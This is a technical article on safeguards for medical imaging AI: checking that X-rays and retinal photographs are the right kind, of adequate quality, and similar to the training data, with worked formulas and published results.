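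The check fails when an entry is missing or wrong. In the chest X-rays that Selby and colleagues examined, the direction of view was often missing and sometimes wrong. Software that required this entry would refuse almost half of those images, however good they were, while software that skipped the check when the entry was blank would leave the same images unchecked. The São Paulo images with mislabelled body parts would have passed any check that relied on the recorded examination.

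Errors in age and sex are harder to notice because the image is suitable. The 16Bit network uses the child's sex as well as the image. Girls mature earlier than boys, so entering the wrong sex can change the result even when the X-ray is good, and checking the body part or view will not reveal the error. If the age is wrong, a program with age limits, such as BoneView, may reject an X-ray it could have rated or accept one it should have rejected.

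Developers can sometimes remove the need for an age limit by extending their software to the excluded ages. Martin and colleagues write that BoneXpert's previous version did not cover boys under two and a half or girls under two. It rejected most but not all images of less mature hands, and users were responsible for excluding them. The developers extended version 3 to newborns.

### Classifying the picture itself

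A separate classifier can sort images by body part and view before the bone age network receives them. It does not depend on the header, so it can catch an elbow labelled as a hand. Yi and colleagues suggest this but point out that developers must collect and label unsuitable images as well as suitable ones.

The choice of categories matters too. A classifier with only the categories "hand", "elbow" and "chest" must put a flower into one of the three, so it needs a category for everything else. The training examples in that category affect which images it will catch. Ahmed and colleagues tested this effect in a general-purpose model rather than a body part classifier. After training with right images and black ones, the model declined every black image but still answered 92% of the wrong pictures. When wrong images from the same field replaced the black ones, it answered 5% of pictures from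 other fields. Training on wrong images from other fields worked less well, as the model still answered 48% of wrong images from the same field. For bone age software, this suggests that feet and elbows would be more useful training examples than flowers and cars.

Miah and colleagues tested a more general gate, which compares the image with the question using CLIP, a network that matches pictures with descriptions. It correctly classified 83.5% of cases as matching, unrelated or blank, but let through 10% of the unsuitable images. Its other errors imply that it refused up to 36% of the suitable ones. In the best case, combining it with the model's own classification and other signals reduced these figures to about 9% and at most 21%. A refusal rate near 21% would still be far too high for a busy X-ray department. Distinguishing a hand from a chest is much easier, so a specialised classifier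 should refuse fewer suitable images, but a hospital would need to measure that on its own X-rays.

It is difficult to check whether an X-ray shows a left or a right hand, because a mirrored left hand looks like a right hand. The letter that the radiographer places beside the hand can show which it is, if it is in the picture. The side hardly matters for estimating bone age, and *Agreement between three state-of-the-art deep learning bone age estimation models* used 4,103 right hands and 3,086 left ones. But naming the wrong side in a fracture report could lead to treatment of the wrong arm. The position of the heart usually reveals a mirrored chest X-ray, but a few people have their heart on the right, and a gate that rejected every apparently mirrored image would reject theirs.

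Images with inverted greys, where bones appear dark on a light background, are easier to handle. Software can reverse the greys instead of refusing the image, although a mistaken correction would spoil a good one. Similar small changes can affect a model's results. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) describes a University of Maryland test in which a leading bone age network did well on images from new sources but gave inconsistent results after simple transformations.

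### Finding the anatomy first

BoneXpert gives an answer only if it finds at least eight usable bones, so it does not need a collection of unsuitable images. This test rejects pictures of flowers as well as X-rays of elbows. Deep learning programs can work similarly, with one network to locate the bones and another to rate them, but only if the first network can report that it found nothing. If it always returns the best match for each bone, it will return matches from a chest X-ray too.

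Checking for the expected anatomy does not catch an image that shows the right bones but belongs to another patient. It also rejects images from some patients with unusual anatomy, who need an expert's opinion. An image of a hand with several missing or malformed bones may fail the check, and a chest program that required two normal lungs would reject an image from a patient who had lost one to surgery.

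### Checking the set of views and the patient

Some examinations need several pictures. A broken wrist may look intact from the front, so doctors usually want a side view as well. Software can compare the views its classifier recognises with the list required for the examination. Counting the files is not enough, because someone might have sent the same frontal view twice. The check will also stop some examinations that cannot be completed, such as when a patient is in too much pain to turn the arm for the second picture. That patient may well have a fracture, so the software should send the incomplete set to a person promptly.

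The images must also belong to the right patient. Comparing the name, date of birth and patient number in each file with those on the request will catch an image filed in the wrong folder, but not an X-ray taken under the wrong name, because all the entries will agree.

The image alone is little help in recognising that it belongs to the wrong patient. When Miah and colleagues replaced chest X-rays with other chest X-rays in one set of questions, their CLIP-based score did no better than chance at telling the right image from the wrong one. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) swapped chest X-rays for ones with the opposite correct answer. Four of the models still gave their original answer to about half of the questions they had first answered correctly. Those models clearly relied too little on the image,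 but even a perfect reader would have trouble noticing that the patient had been swapped, because another adult's chest X-ray is just as suitable for answering whether there is fluid around the lungs.

Sometimes the result conflicts with the patient's record. A bone age of 14 in a five-year-old could mean that the X-ray belongs to another child or that someone mistyped the date of birth. It could also be a sign of a serious hormone disorder, which the examination is meant to find. Software should therefore flag such a result, rather than discard it as an error, so that a person can check the child's identity and the image before anyone uses it.

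## Detecting images of poor quality

An X-ray of the correct patient and body part can still be too poor to show what the doctor needs to see. It may be blurred, badly exposed or over-sharpened. The patient may have turned to one side or taken too shallow a breath, or part of the body that should be visible may be cut off or covered. Different defects cause models to make different mistakes.

### How a defect becomes a wrong answer

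Radiographers ask patients to breathe in deeply for a chest X-ray so that their lungs expand. After a shallow breath, the lower lungs are compressed and look whiter, much as they do in pneumonia, and the heart looks wider. If the patient has turned slightly, one lung looks darker than the other. Excessive edge enhancement can make normal lung markings look like scarring. A model that has learned to associate these appearances with disease will raise a false alarm.

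Other defects hide disease, which is more dangerous when software reports normal images by itself. A little fluid around the lung collects first in the corner between the diaphragm and the ribs, so an image that cuts off this corner can look normal. A shoulder blade or a pacemaker can cover a small tumour. Fine fractures can disappear in blur or in the grain of an underexposed image. In X-rays of joints, a slight turn of the limb makes the bones overlap and may hide a fracture.

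### Formulas and trained networks

Developers can write a formula for one particular defect or train a network on images that people have labelled as good or bad.

Many of the formulas copy what radiographers do by eye. *CXReasonAgent* (2026), a system that explains its readings of chest X-rays, judges the depth of breath by counting the ribs visible above the diaphragm. It detects rotation by comparing the distances from the inner ends of the two collarbones to the spine. For exposure, *Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images* (2026) uses the deviation index, which many X-ray machines write into the file header:

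$$DI = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{EI}{EI_T}\right)$$

Here *EI* measures the exposure at the detector and *EI_T* is the target for that examination. An index of 0 means the exposure was on target, and +3 means it was about twice the target. The picture is a poor guide to exposure because digital machines adjust its brightness before anyone sees it.

A formula detects only one kind of defect, and someone has to choose its cutoff for rejecting an image. *Multimodal Human-AI Synergy for Medical Imaging Quality Control* (2025) uses 11 criteria for chest X-rays alone. One requires the collarbones to be centred to within 5 mm.

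A trained network needs no formula, but it learns the opinions of the people who labelled its examples. In *Retaking assessment system based on the inspiratory state of chest X-ray image*, Matsubara, Teramoto and colleagues (2025) trained a network to decide whether a shallow breath makes a repeat X-ray necessary. They built it because radiographers disagree about this, but that disagreement also makes it hard to determine the right label.

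Many recent systems combine the two methods. *Application of multi-scale feature extraction and explainable machine learning* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes one for frontal chest X-rays of standing patients. A network outlines the lungs, shoulder blades and collarbones. The software then calculates five numbers: the share of each lung that a shoulder blade covers, the tilt of each collarbone, and the difference between the tilts. A second model, trained on the verdicts of three radiologists, uses these numbers to pass or fail the image.

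On 385 test images, this model had an area under the curve of 0.98, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen good image above a randomly chosen bad one. The paper also reports an accuracy of 93.8%, a sensitivity of 87.3% and a specificity of 90.4%. These cannot all describe the same setting, because accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity. The figures for a simpler rule, with one fixed limit for each of the five numbers, are consistent and imply that it passed 64 of the 69 good images and rejected 313 of the 316 bad ones.

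Chen, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Quality Assurance*, took a similar approach to X-rays of the lower spine. Their first network outlines landmarks such as the vertebrae and the rim of the pelvis. The software then checks which landmarks are present and measures position, brightness, contrast and rotation. Two of the formulas are

$$\text{contrast} = \frac{L_{\text{spine}} - L_{\text{background}}}{L_{\text{background}}}, \qquad \text{rotation} = \frac{\delta_a}{\delta_b}$$

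where *L* is average brightness, and δ*a* and δ*b* are the distances from the left and right sides of a vertebra to the bony ridge at its centre. A rotation ratio of 1 means that the patient faced the machine squarely. A classifier combines the measurements and labels the image "qualified" or "unqualified".

| | Front view | Side view |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 84.7% |
| Bad images stopped | 93.0% | 72.7% |
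| Good images passed | 73.2% | 94.2% |

Half of the images in this dataset were bad, but Chen and colleagues write that departments reject only about 9% of digital X-rays. At that rate, 1,000 front views would include 90 bad ones. The classifier would reject about 84 of those and 244 of the good images, so roughly three in four rejections would be unnecessary.

### Poor for a person, poor for the model

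In a study by Ma and colleagues, radiologists failed 1,472 of 1,926 chest X-rays (76%) on positioning. The X-rays came from a working hospital, and it is hard to believe that three quarters of them were useless for diagnosis. Ma and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 1.1% to 4% of images met every guideline criterion. An image can fall well short of such criteria and still support a reliable diagnosis. The study tested whether the software agrees with radiologists about positioning, but not whether a diagnostic model makes more mistakes on the images that fail.

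Developers designed general-purpose quality scores for everyday photographs or for comparing processed images. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) warns that these scores may not match clinicians' judgement.

A model can also fail on an image that a person can read easily. *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)* (Santomartino, Putman and colleagues, 2025) summarises the University of Maryland "stress tests" of 16Bit's network, the one that assigned bone ages to flowers and cars. The tests used 1,425 images from the 2017 competition's collection and 1,202 from the Digital Hand Atlas. The researchers rotated and flipped the images, changed the brightness and contrast, inverted the greys, added a left or right marker, and reduced the resolution.

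*Stress Testing Deep Learning Models*, a summary of the published paper, reports that 15 of the 21 alterations significantly increased the network's average error and none significantly reduced it. Horizontal flips, contrast changes and an added "L" made no significant difference on the competition's images but increased the error on those from the atlas.

A radiologist who sees an upside-down image of a hand can simply rotate it. AuntMinnie reports that turning the hand upside down lowered the average predicted bone age from 135.2 to 97.8 months (about 11.3 to 8.2 years). The average error rose from 6.9 to 45.2 months, with 30% more errors large enough to change the diagnosis.

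When the team presented the results at a conference, a 16Bit representative asked how often such images occur in practice. Santomartino agreed that some of the alterations were extreme, but said that rotated and oversaturated images are not uncommon and that milder changes also increased the error. But software can correct an upside-down image of a hand instead of rejecting it, as it can with inverted greys.

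Developers can also train the model to tolerate such changes. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) describes a bone age network trained on altered hand X-rays. Its average error was 5.6 months on images altered in the same ways. This is a good result, but it is weak evidence of how the network would handle alterations the developers did not think of.

To base the quality limit on the diagnostic model's accuracy, developers need to test the model on images with known answers and find the quality level below which it makes too many errors. Artificial blur is easy to add, but it may not resemble the blur caused by a child moving. Pairs of images from patients who needed a repeat would be better, because the good image shows what the bad one should have shown. *Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images* used such pairs, but there were too few to label quality on a large scale.

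Without such a test, disagreement between software and people is hard to interpret. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes an Indian trial in which human graders found the photographs of 50 of 686 eyes unreadable. The AI rejected four of the 50 and graded the rest, including all 21 eyes clouded by cataracts. It may have detected details that the graders could not see, but an autonomous system should not issue a result on that assumption.

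### The quality gate in autonomous eye screening

The best-documented image-quality check in an autonomous system is in IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), which looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of it at ten American primary care practices, where staff with no experience of eye photography operated the camera after four hours of training.

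The operator takes two photographs of each eye. Separate detectors check whether they show the right area of the retina and whether focus, colour balance and exposure are adequate. Within seconds the software accepts the photographs or indicates whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops, which can take half an hour, and may try three more times. If the last attempt fails, the software outputs "insufficient quality".

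Only 64.7% of patients had acceptable images on the first attempt, and 23.6% needed drops to dilate their pupils. In the end, 819 of the 852 patients with a reference grading received a result (96.1% coverage). Ten of the other 33 had more than mild retinopathy, the condition the software is meant to find.

The trial's main figures exclude these 33 patients. Readers can use the published counts to add them back, either as software failures or as referrals to an eye doctor.

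| | Left out | Counted as failures | Sent to an eye doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients identified or sent on | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 183 of 208 (88.0%) |
| Other patients correctly cleared | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |

If the 33 patients without a result count as failures, sensitivity drops below the trial's target of 85%. If the clinic refers all of them, the share of diseased patients who reach a doctor is slightly higher than the headline sensitivity, but there are 23 extra referrals. The safety of rejecting images therefore depends on what the clinic does afterward. The US regulator's review, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, counts 38 patients without a result instead of 33. It warns that a patient who gets no result even after the drops may have sight-threatening disease and should see an eye care provider.

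The paper also gives a "worst case" sensitivity of 80.7%, but this concerns a different group of patients. It was calculated by assuming that the software was wrong about all 40 patients who had no reference grading.

Coverage was much lower in a German study that allowed neither repeats nor eye drops. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) examined 875 patients at a diabetes hospital. Staff could not obtain photographs of 92 patients, and the software rejected those of another 228. That left 555 patients, or 63.4%, with a result, close to the American trial's 64.7% success rate on the first attempt. The patients and cameras differed, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but repeats and drops probably explain much of the gap between 63% and 96%.

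The German team also compared the software's four disease grades with those from an eye doctor's examination. The grades matched exactly in 54.2% of patients with a result, but in only 34.2% of all patients examined. Most of the mismatches among patients with a result were overestimates. Eye doctors could read 5.1% of the available photographs that the software had rejected, and the software accepted 2.8% that the doctors could not read.

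### Who is left without a result

In the German study, patients without a result were older and often sicker than the rest. Patients with a result averaged 46 years old, compared with 61 for those whose photographs the software rejected and 64 for those whom staff could not photograph. Pupils shrink and lenses cloud with age, and both changes keep light from reaching the camera. The software rejected photographs from 26% of all patients, but from 12 of the 20 with a cataract obscuring the left retina. Staff could not photograph 10.5% of all patients, but the figure was 37% among those with severe retinopathy in the left eye, who were some of the patients who most needed the examination.

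In the American trial, 47% of the 73 patients left out of the main analysis were Black, compared with 28% of those included. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, although the difference between these two percentages would be significant in a simple comparison. Of the 73 patients, 40 had no reference grading, so the software was not responsible for all the exclusions.

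Children can be hard to photograph too. *Retinograd-AI* grades the quality of a special type of retinal photograph taken of people with inherited eye diseases. It judged only 39% of photographs usable for patients under 15, compared with about 80% for those over 30. The gap between diseases was even larger, with 93% usable for one faulty gene and 27% for another. A single rejection rate for all patients would hide these differences.

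Chest X-rays pose the same problem for people who cannot stand or move their arms. Radiographers ask patients to roll their shoulders forward, which moves the shoulder blades away from the lungs. Ma and colleagues started with a sample of 2,100 and excluded 103 critically ill patients who could not stand and 45 who had limited arm movement after surgery. Their software would probably fail many of these patients' images, but its published accuracy does not cover them.

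Suppose a gate rejects 5% of 900 X-rays from patients who can stand and 50% of 100 X-rays taken at the bedside. It rejects only 9.5% of the images overall, but more than half of those come from the sickest tenth of patients. A stricter limit might lower the error rate among accepted images while widening the gap in rejection rates between the two groups. Hospitals should therefore compare rejection rates by age, illness and mobility before they choose a limit.

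### When to repeat the image

Repeating a retinal photograph takes a few minutes, and the eye drops carry very little risk. Hunfeld and colleagues cite a study in which the drops triggered acute glaucoma in two of 6,760 people. The radiation from a repeat X-ray is tiny for a hand but considerably greater for the lower spine, where the beam must pass through the whole trunk. A rate of unnecessary repeats that is acceptable for hand X-rays that assess bone age may therefore be too high for spine X-rays.

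Strict quality limits can expose patients to a lot of radiation. A department that repeated every chest X-ray that failed the standard in Ma and colleagues' study would make about 760 extra exposures for every 1,000 patients. With Chen and colleagues' classifier, it would repeat about 330 of every 1,000 front views of the spine.

The best time to repeat an image is while the patient is still at the machine. Chen and colleagues write that staff usually discover poor spine X-rays only afterwards, when the patient may have to be called back and the diagnosis is delayed. An immediate check also helps staff improve. In the German study, the software rejected 46.9% of one medical student's photographs on the first day and none on the fourth. After a break of more than six months, the rate rose to 18.8%.

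A breathless patient cannot hold a deep breath, even with practice. A second X-ray is worthwhile if the defect matters for the diagnosis and the patient can correct it, for example by taking off a necklace. Otherwise the first image should go to a radiologist, who may be able to answer the clinical question despite the defect.

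## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

An X-ray can be sharp, correctly labelled and of the right body part and still show something missing from the model's training data. A child may have a rare bone disorder, or a patient may have a pacemaker when the developers trained the model only on people without one. The disease may be one that nobody labelled, the patient may be a newborn when the youngest child in the training data was two, or the hospital may have bought a detector that renders bone differently.

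A model's output for such an image is hard to predict. *BoneAgeTW2* (2026), which describes an open-source bone age program, warns that severe skeletal dysplasia may make the program detect the wrong bones. The program has not been clinically validated, so nobody knows how often this happens or how inaccurate the bone age would be. BoneXpert can discard a single bone that does not fit its model, but a network that turns the whole image into one answer has no separate parts to discard. For such networks, researchers score how unusual the whole image is and reject images that score above a chosen limit.

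### Gross and subtle departures

Researchers usually call an obvious departure from the training data "far" and a subtle one "near". In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) give the example of a model for frontal chest X-rays, for which a side view of the chest is near and a picture that is not an X-ray is far. To create near cases for a test, researchers often withhold a disease from training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) does this, and takes its far cases from other kinds of medical image.

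A gate that checks for the right kind of image should already reject most inputs that are very different from the training data. It still accepts images showing a pacemaker, a rare disorder or a disease that the training data did not label, so adding a score for unfamiliarity is useful mainly if it catches these subtler cases.

An image can differ from the training data in its appearance alone, which is called covariate shift, or because it shows a disease the model wasn't trained on, which is called semantic shift. A new X-ray detector, for example, changes the grey levels but not the correct diagnosis, so a robust model can still recognise pneumonia. But if a model can identify only five lung diseases and the patient has a sixth, every answer it can give is wrong. The distinction is less clear for software that only separates normal X-rays from abnormal ones, because "abnormal" is the right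 answer for any disease. Such software may still give an unfamiliar disease a low abnormality score because it resembles none of the known ones.

*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that tested models on both known and new findings. Teams received about 143,000 chest X-rays labelled for 30 categories. The organisers then tested the models on six findings without training labels, including goitre (an enlarged thyroid) and scoliosis, which teams could describe to their models in words. The best mean average precision, a ranking score with a maximum of 1, was 0.59 on the known categories and 0.43 on the new findings. The test images differed too, so novelty may not explain the whole gap.

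The competition scored models on recognition, not on whether they could flag an X-ray as unfamiliar. In its training labels, an X-ray whose only abnormality fell outside the 30 categories had a zero for every category, and Dong and colleagues warn against reading this as a normal X-ray. Software that treated "no known disease found" as "normal" would wrongly clear the patient with the goitre.

### Confident and wrong

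Suppose a network decides whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs. Its last layer combines the features of the image into a score *z* and converts the score into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 4 gives 98%. Even if every training image scored between −6 and 6, an image unlike the training images that scores 10 gets a probability of 99.995%. The formula that converts scores to probabilities ignores distance from the training data, so such an image can lie far from the decision boundary and look like a very easy case. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024) cites a theoretical result that networks built with rectified linear units, a very common component, assign high confidence to images far from their training data.

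The features themselves add to the problem, because training only rewards features that help separate the known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', since training had never required the network to tell the two apart. A detector that measured distances between features did barely better than chance at picking out the dogs.

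*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the radiology company Harrison.ai tested its own model on an artificial chest X-ray with an apple inside the chest. The model reported a left breast prosthesis and kept its high confidence when challenged. On one of the first X-rays ever taken, its confidence was 0.76, compared with 0.80 or more on ordinary cases. Confidence should fall on unfamiliar images, but this drop is small and comes from a single image. Harrison.ai says its system rejects inputs that it identifies as out of distribution, but the report gives no figures on how many it catches.

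A network's confidence can be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a network to name the instrument in pictures from gallbladder operations. For pictures the network labelled "grasper", the average probability it gave that label was 79% on familiar pictures and 94% on pictures of robotic kidney surgery in pigs.

### Six scores and what each assumes

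The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability. If the network gives each possible answer *k* a raw score *z_k*, the softmax formula converts these into probabilities, and the largest one is the score:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad s = \max_k p_k$$

The software flags an image when *s* is low. This assumes that the model is uncertain about unfamiliar images, which was not true of the apple.

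The energy score uses the same raw scores but keeps their overall size:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

High energy means the network detected little evidence for any answer. Suppose one image has raw scores of 6 and 2, and another has 1 and −3. The softmax probability is 98.2% for both, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The energies are −6.0 and −1.0, so a suitable limit would flag only the second image. This method relies on unfamiliar images producing low raw scores, so it fails when an odd shape strongly resembles something in the training data.

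Ensemble disagreement requires several networks, each trained separately. With *M* networks that give probabilities *p*⁽ᵐ⁾, and with *H* for entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the answers, the disagreement is

$$D = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p^{(m)}\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

If two networks both give a probability of 50%, *D* is zero because their predictions match, even though both are uncertain. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, *D* is 0.64, close to its maximum of 0.69 for two networks and two possible answers. The method assumes that the networks' predictions match on images like the training data and differ on others. But networks trained on the same images may make the same mistakes.

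Other scores ignore the answer and measure how far the image's features *h* are from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how the features vary together:

$$d = \min_c \sqrt{(h - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma_c^{-1}\, (h - \mu_c)}$$

Here μ*_c* is the average of the features for training images of class *c*, and Σ*_c* is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The formula assumes that each class forms a single oval cloud in feature space and that unfamiliar images fall outside the clouds.

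An invented example with two features shows what the covariance adds. A program measures the length *a* and width *b* of a finger bone, both in standard deviations from the average for the child's age. Long bones are usually wide too, and the correlation is 0.8. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d^2 = \frac{a^2 - 1.6\,ab + b^2}{0.36}$$

| | Long, wide bone | Long, narrow bone |
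|---|---|---|
| Length *a* | 2 | 2 |
| Width *b* | 2 | −2 |
| Ordinary distance from the average | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.1 | 6.3 |

If the measurements follow a normal distribution, 95% of children have a Mahalanobis distance below 2.45. A limit at that value accepts the long, wide bone and flags the long, narrow one. Long, narrow finger bones are typical of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue. A rule that checked length and width separately would treat the two bones alike. *AT-CXR* uses the same formula, with a single cloud for all its reference images.

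Nearest-neighbour distance does without the oval cloud. It is the distance from the new image to the *k*-th closest training image, *x*₍ₖ₎:

$$d_k = \lVert h(x) - h(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

This method works for clouds of any shape, but it assumes that every familiar image has close neighbours. If the training data included only three children with a certain bone disorder and *k* is 10, the program may flag the next such child as unfamiliar. Anudeep and Sundaresan describe this as a general problem in medicine, where many diseases are rare and detectors confuse them with diseases absent from the training data.

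Reconstruction error needs a second network *R*, which developers train to compress familiar images and rebuild them:

$$r = \lVert x - R(x) \rVert^2$$

Using reconstruction error to detect unfamiliar images relies on the assumption that the network rebuilds them badly. This may fail because a flexible network can copy things it has never seen, and because a small tumour changes so few pixels that it hardly affects the total error.

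### Results on medical images

Studies usually report the area under the curve, which here measures how well a method ranks out-of-distribution images as more unusual than familiar ones. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For chest X-ray models, images very unlike the training data seem fairly easy to detect. *FRODO* (2019) used the Mahalanobis distance to reject side views and unrelated images given to a model for frontal chest X-rays, and this worked clearly better than using the softmax score.

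The results for subtle departures are much worse. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained networks to find fluid around the lungs, using only chest X-rays without medical devices. They then tested whether detectors noticed pacemakers. In a separate experiment they trained on men and tested on women. For one of their two network designs, the areas under the curve were:

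| | Unseen pacemaker | Unseen sex |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Mahalanobis distance, best layer | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Three of the four detectors were little better than guessing at recognising X-rays with pacemakers, even though a pacemaker is a bright metal object. The network was trained to find fluid, which did not require its last layer to retain information about pacemakers. Earlier layers retained more, but the researchers could identify the best layer only by testing on the pacemaker images. When they added artificial squares and rings to X-rays, the best layer was different for each shape, so a hospital cannot choose the best layer for a kind of unusual image it has not yet seen.

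In the broadest recent medical comparison, Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 scores for recognising inputs unlike the training data. The three tasks were recognising dividing cells in tissue slides, naming instruments in gallbladder surgery, and detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. None used X-rays. Inputs that differed subtly from the training data included other tumour types, other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours. Those that differed greatly included cells from other medical tests, eye surgery, and heart scans.

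| | Tissue, subtle / gross | Surgery, subtle / gross | Brain, subtle / gross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.78 |
| Energy | 0.57 / 0.84 | 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.70 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.62 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.38 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.63 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

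Distance scores did better than confidence scores on these images, the reverse of what the same researchers found for everyday photographs. A developer who picks a detector from a general computer vision ranking may therefore pick a poor one for medical images. The surgery results also show that images very unlike the training data are not always easier to detect. Values well below 0.5 mean that the detector tended to rank these images as more familiar than images that resembled the training data.

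Gutbrod and colleagues mark the strong result in the bottom row as potentially misleading. The method needs examples of out-of-distribution images to learn how much weight to give each layer, and a hospital may not have them. It also seems to detect differences in equipment more than differences in disease. It separated tissue almost perfectly when the species, tumour type, scanner and laboratory had all changed, but did much worse when only the tumour type had changed. A detector like this might miss a new disease in images from a familiar machine, yet flag every image from a new one.

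Newer methods have narrowed the gap on some tasks. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) reports areas of 0.96 and 0.93 on chest CT scans from patients without lung cancer, and near-perfect detection of kidney and pancreas scans. Its method also learns from examples of outliers. Rai et al. (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, tested models that match medical images with text. With one of these models, their method scored 0.97 on images that differed greatly from the tissue slides and 0.55 on those that differed subtly, but it perfectly detected even images that differed subtly from the brain scans. On images of the retina, skin and tissue, Anudeep and Sundaresan's detector reduced a standard measure of detection errors by an average of 8%, 13% and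 37% compared with earlier methods.

The overall results resemble those from 2020, when *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, by Cao, Huang and colleagues, tested detectors on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. It concluded that the methods failed on images close to the training data and that users should remain vigilant.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a detector much better than most of these raises mainly false alarms, because out-of-distribution images are rare. Suppose 0.5% of a hospital's 10,000 X-rays are out of distribution, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The number it flags is

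$$0.95 \times 50 + 0.05 \times 9{,}950 = 47.5 + 497.5 = 545$$

Under 9% of the flagged images are truly out of distribution.

The detectors in Gutbrod and colleagues' study would do worse. With the limit set to accept 95% of familiar images, the Mahalanobis distance computed from the last layer missed on average 51% of images that differed subtly from the training data, and the softmax score missed 92%. In the hospital example, the Mahalanobis detector would flag about 522 images, including 24 of the 50 that are out of distribution. The softmax detector would flag about 502, including four of the 50.

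How much this matters depends on what happens to the flagged images. If the software is autonomous and radiologists read the 545 flagged X-rays, the hospital loses about five percentage points of coverage, and the radiologists do work they would have done without the software. That may be acceptable. Repeating all 545 X-rays would be a bad mistake, because a new image will show the same pacemaker. If the software is assistive, radiologists will soon learn to ignore a warning that is wrong more than nine times in ten.

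A stricter limit produces fewer false alarms but misses more unfamiliar images. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of familiar images and caught 60% of unfamiliar ones, it would flag about 130 images, 30 of them correctly, and miss 20 unfamiliar ones.

Developers can also add a second check for flagged images. *AT-CXR* sets its limit at the 95th percentile of its reference images, so it flags about 5% of familiar images by design. The system either passes a flagged image to a person or tests it further, by running the classifier on slightly altered copies or comparing the answers of four networks. It may still issue a result if the classifier's answers are steady and confident enough, or if enough of the networks agree. This recovers many false alarms, but it relies on the same signs of confidence that can mislead on unfamiliar images, so the apple would pass if the classifier consistently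 gave it the same confident answer.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Li and colleagues argue that the whole approach is misconceived and that better formulas will not fix it. A distance score measures whether an image's features are unusual, and a confidence score measures how strongly the model favours one of its known answers over the others. Neither measures whether the image came from a different source than the training data. A classifier can have low confidence on a familiar photograph that shows two objects and high confidence on a foreign one. On photographs that showed more than one object, confidence scores barely separated familiar images from foreign ones, with an area under the curve of about 0.6.

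They also tested the usual remedies. Training a network to be uncertain about a collection of outliers helped it detect most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on familiar objects in altered pictures fell by more than 10%. Ensembles and related methods measure uncertainty caused by too little data, which shrinks as the training set grows, even though images unlike the training data still exist. These experiments used everyday photographs, often with small networks, so the numbers may not apply to X-rays, but the reasoning does, and the pacemaker results fit it well.

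Another objection is that a benchmark can penalise a method for being confident in a correct answer. This matters more to a hospital, which has little reason to care where an image came from if the answer is right. In Gutbrod and colleagues' surgery task, the network was very confident that pictures of bowel polyps contained no instrument. The benchmark counts this confidence against the softmax score, even though the answer is correct when no instrument is in view.

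Anthony and Kamnitsas measured both things in their 2024 study. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on images with these additions. For each score, they calculated how well it separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones and how well it separated wrong answers from right ones. The areas under the curve for one network design were:

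| | Skin: unfamiliar images | Skin: wrong answers | Ultrasound: unfamiliar images | Ultrasound: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

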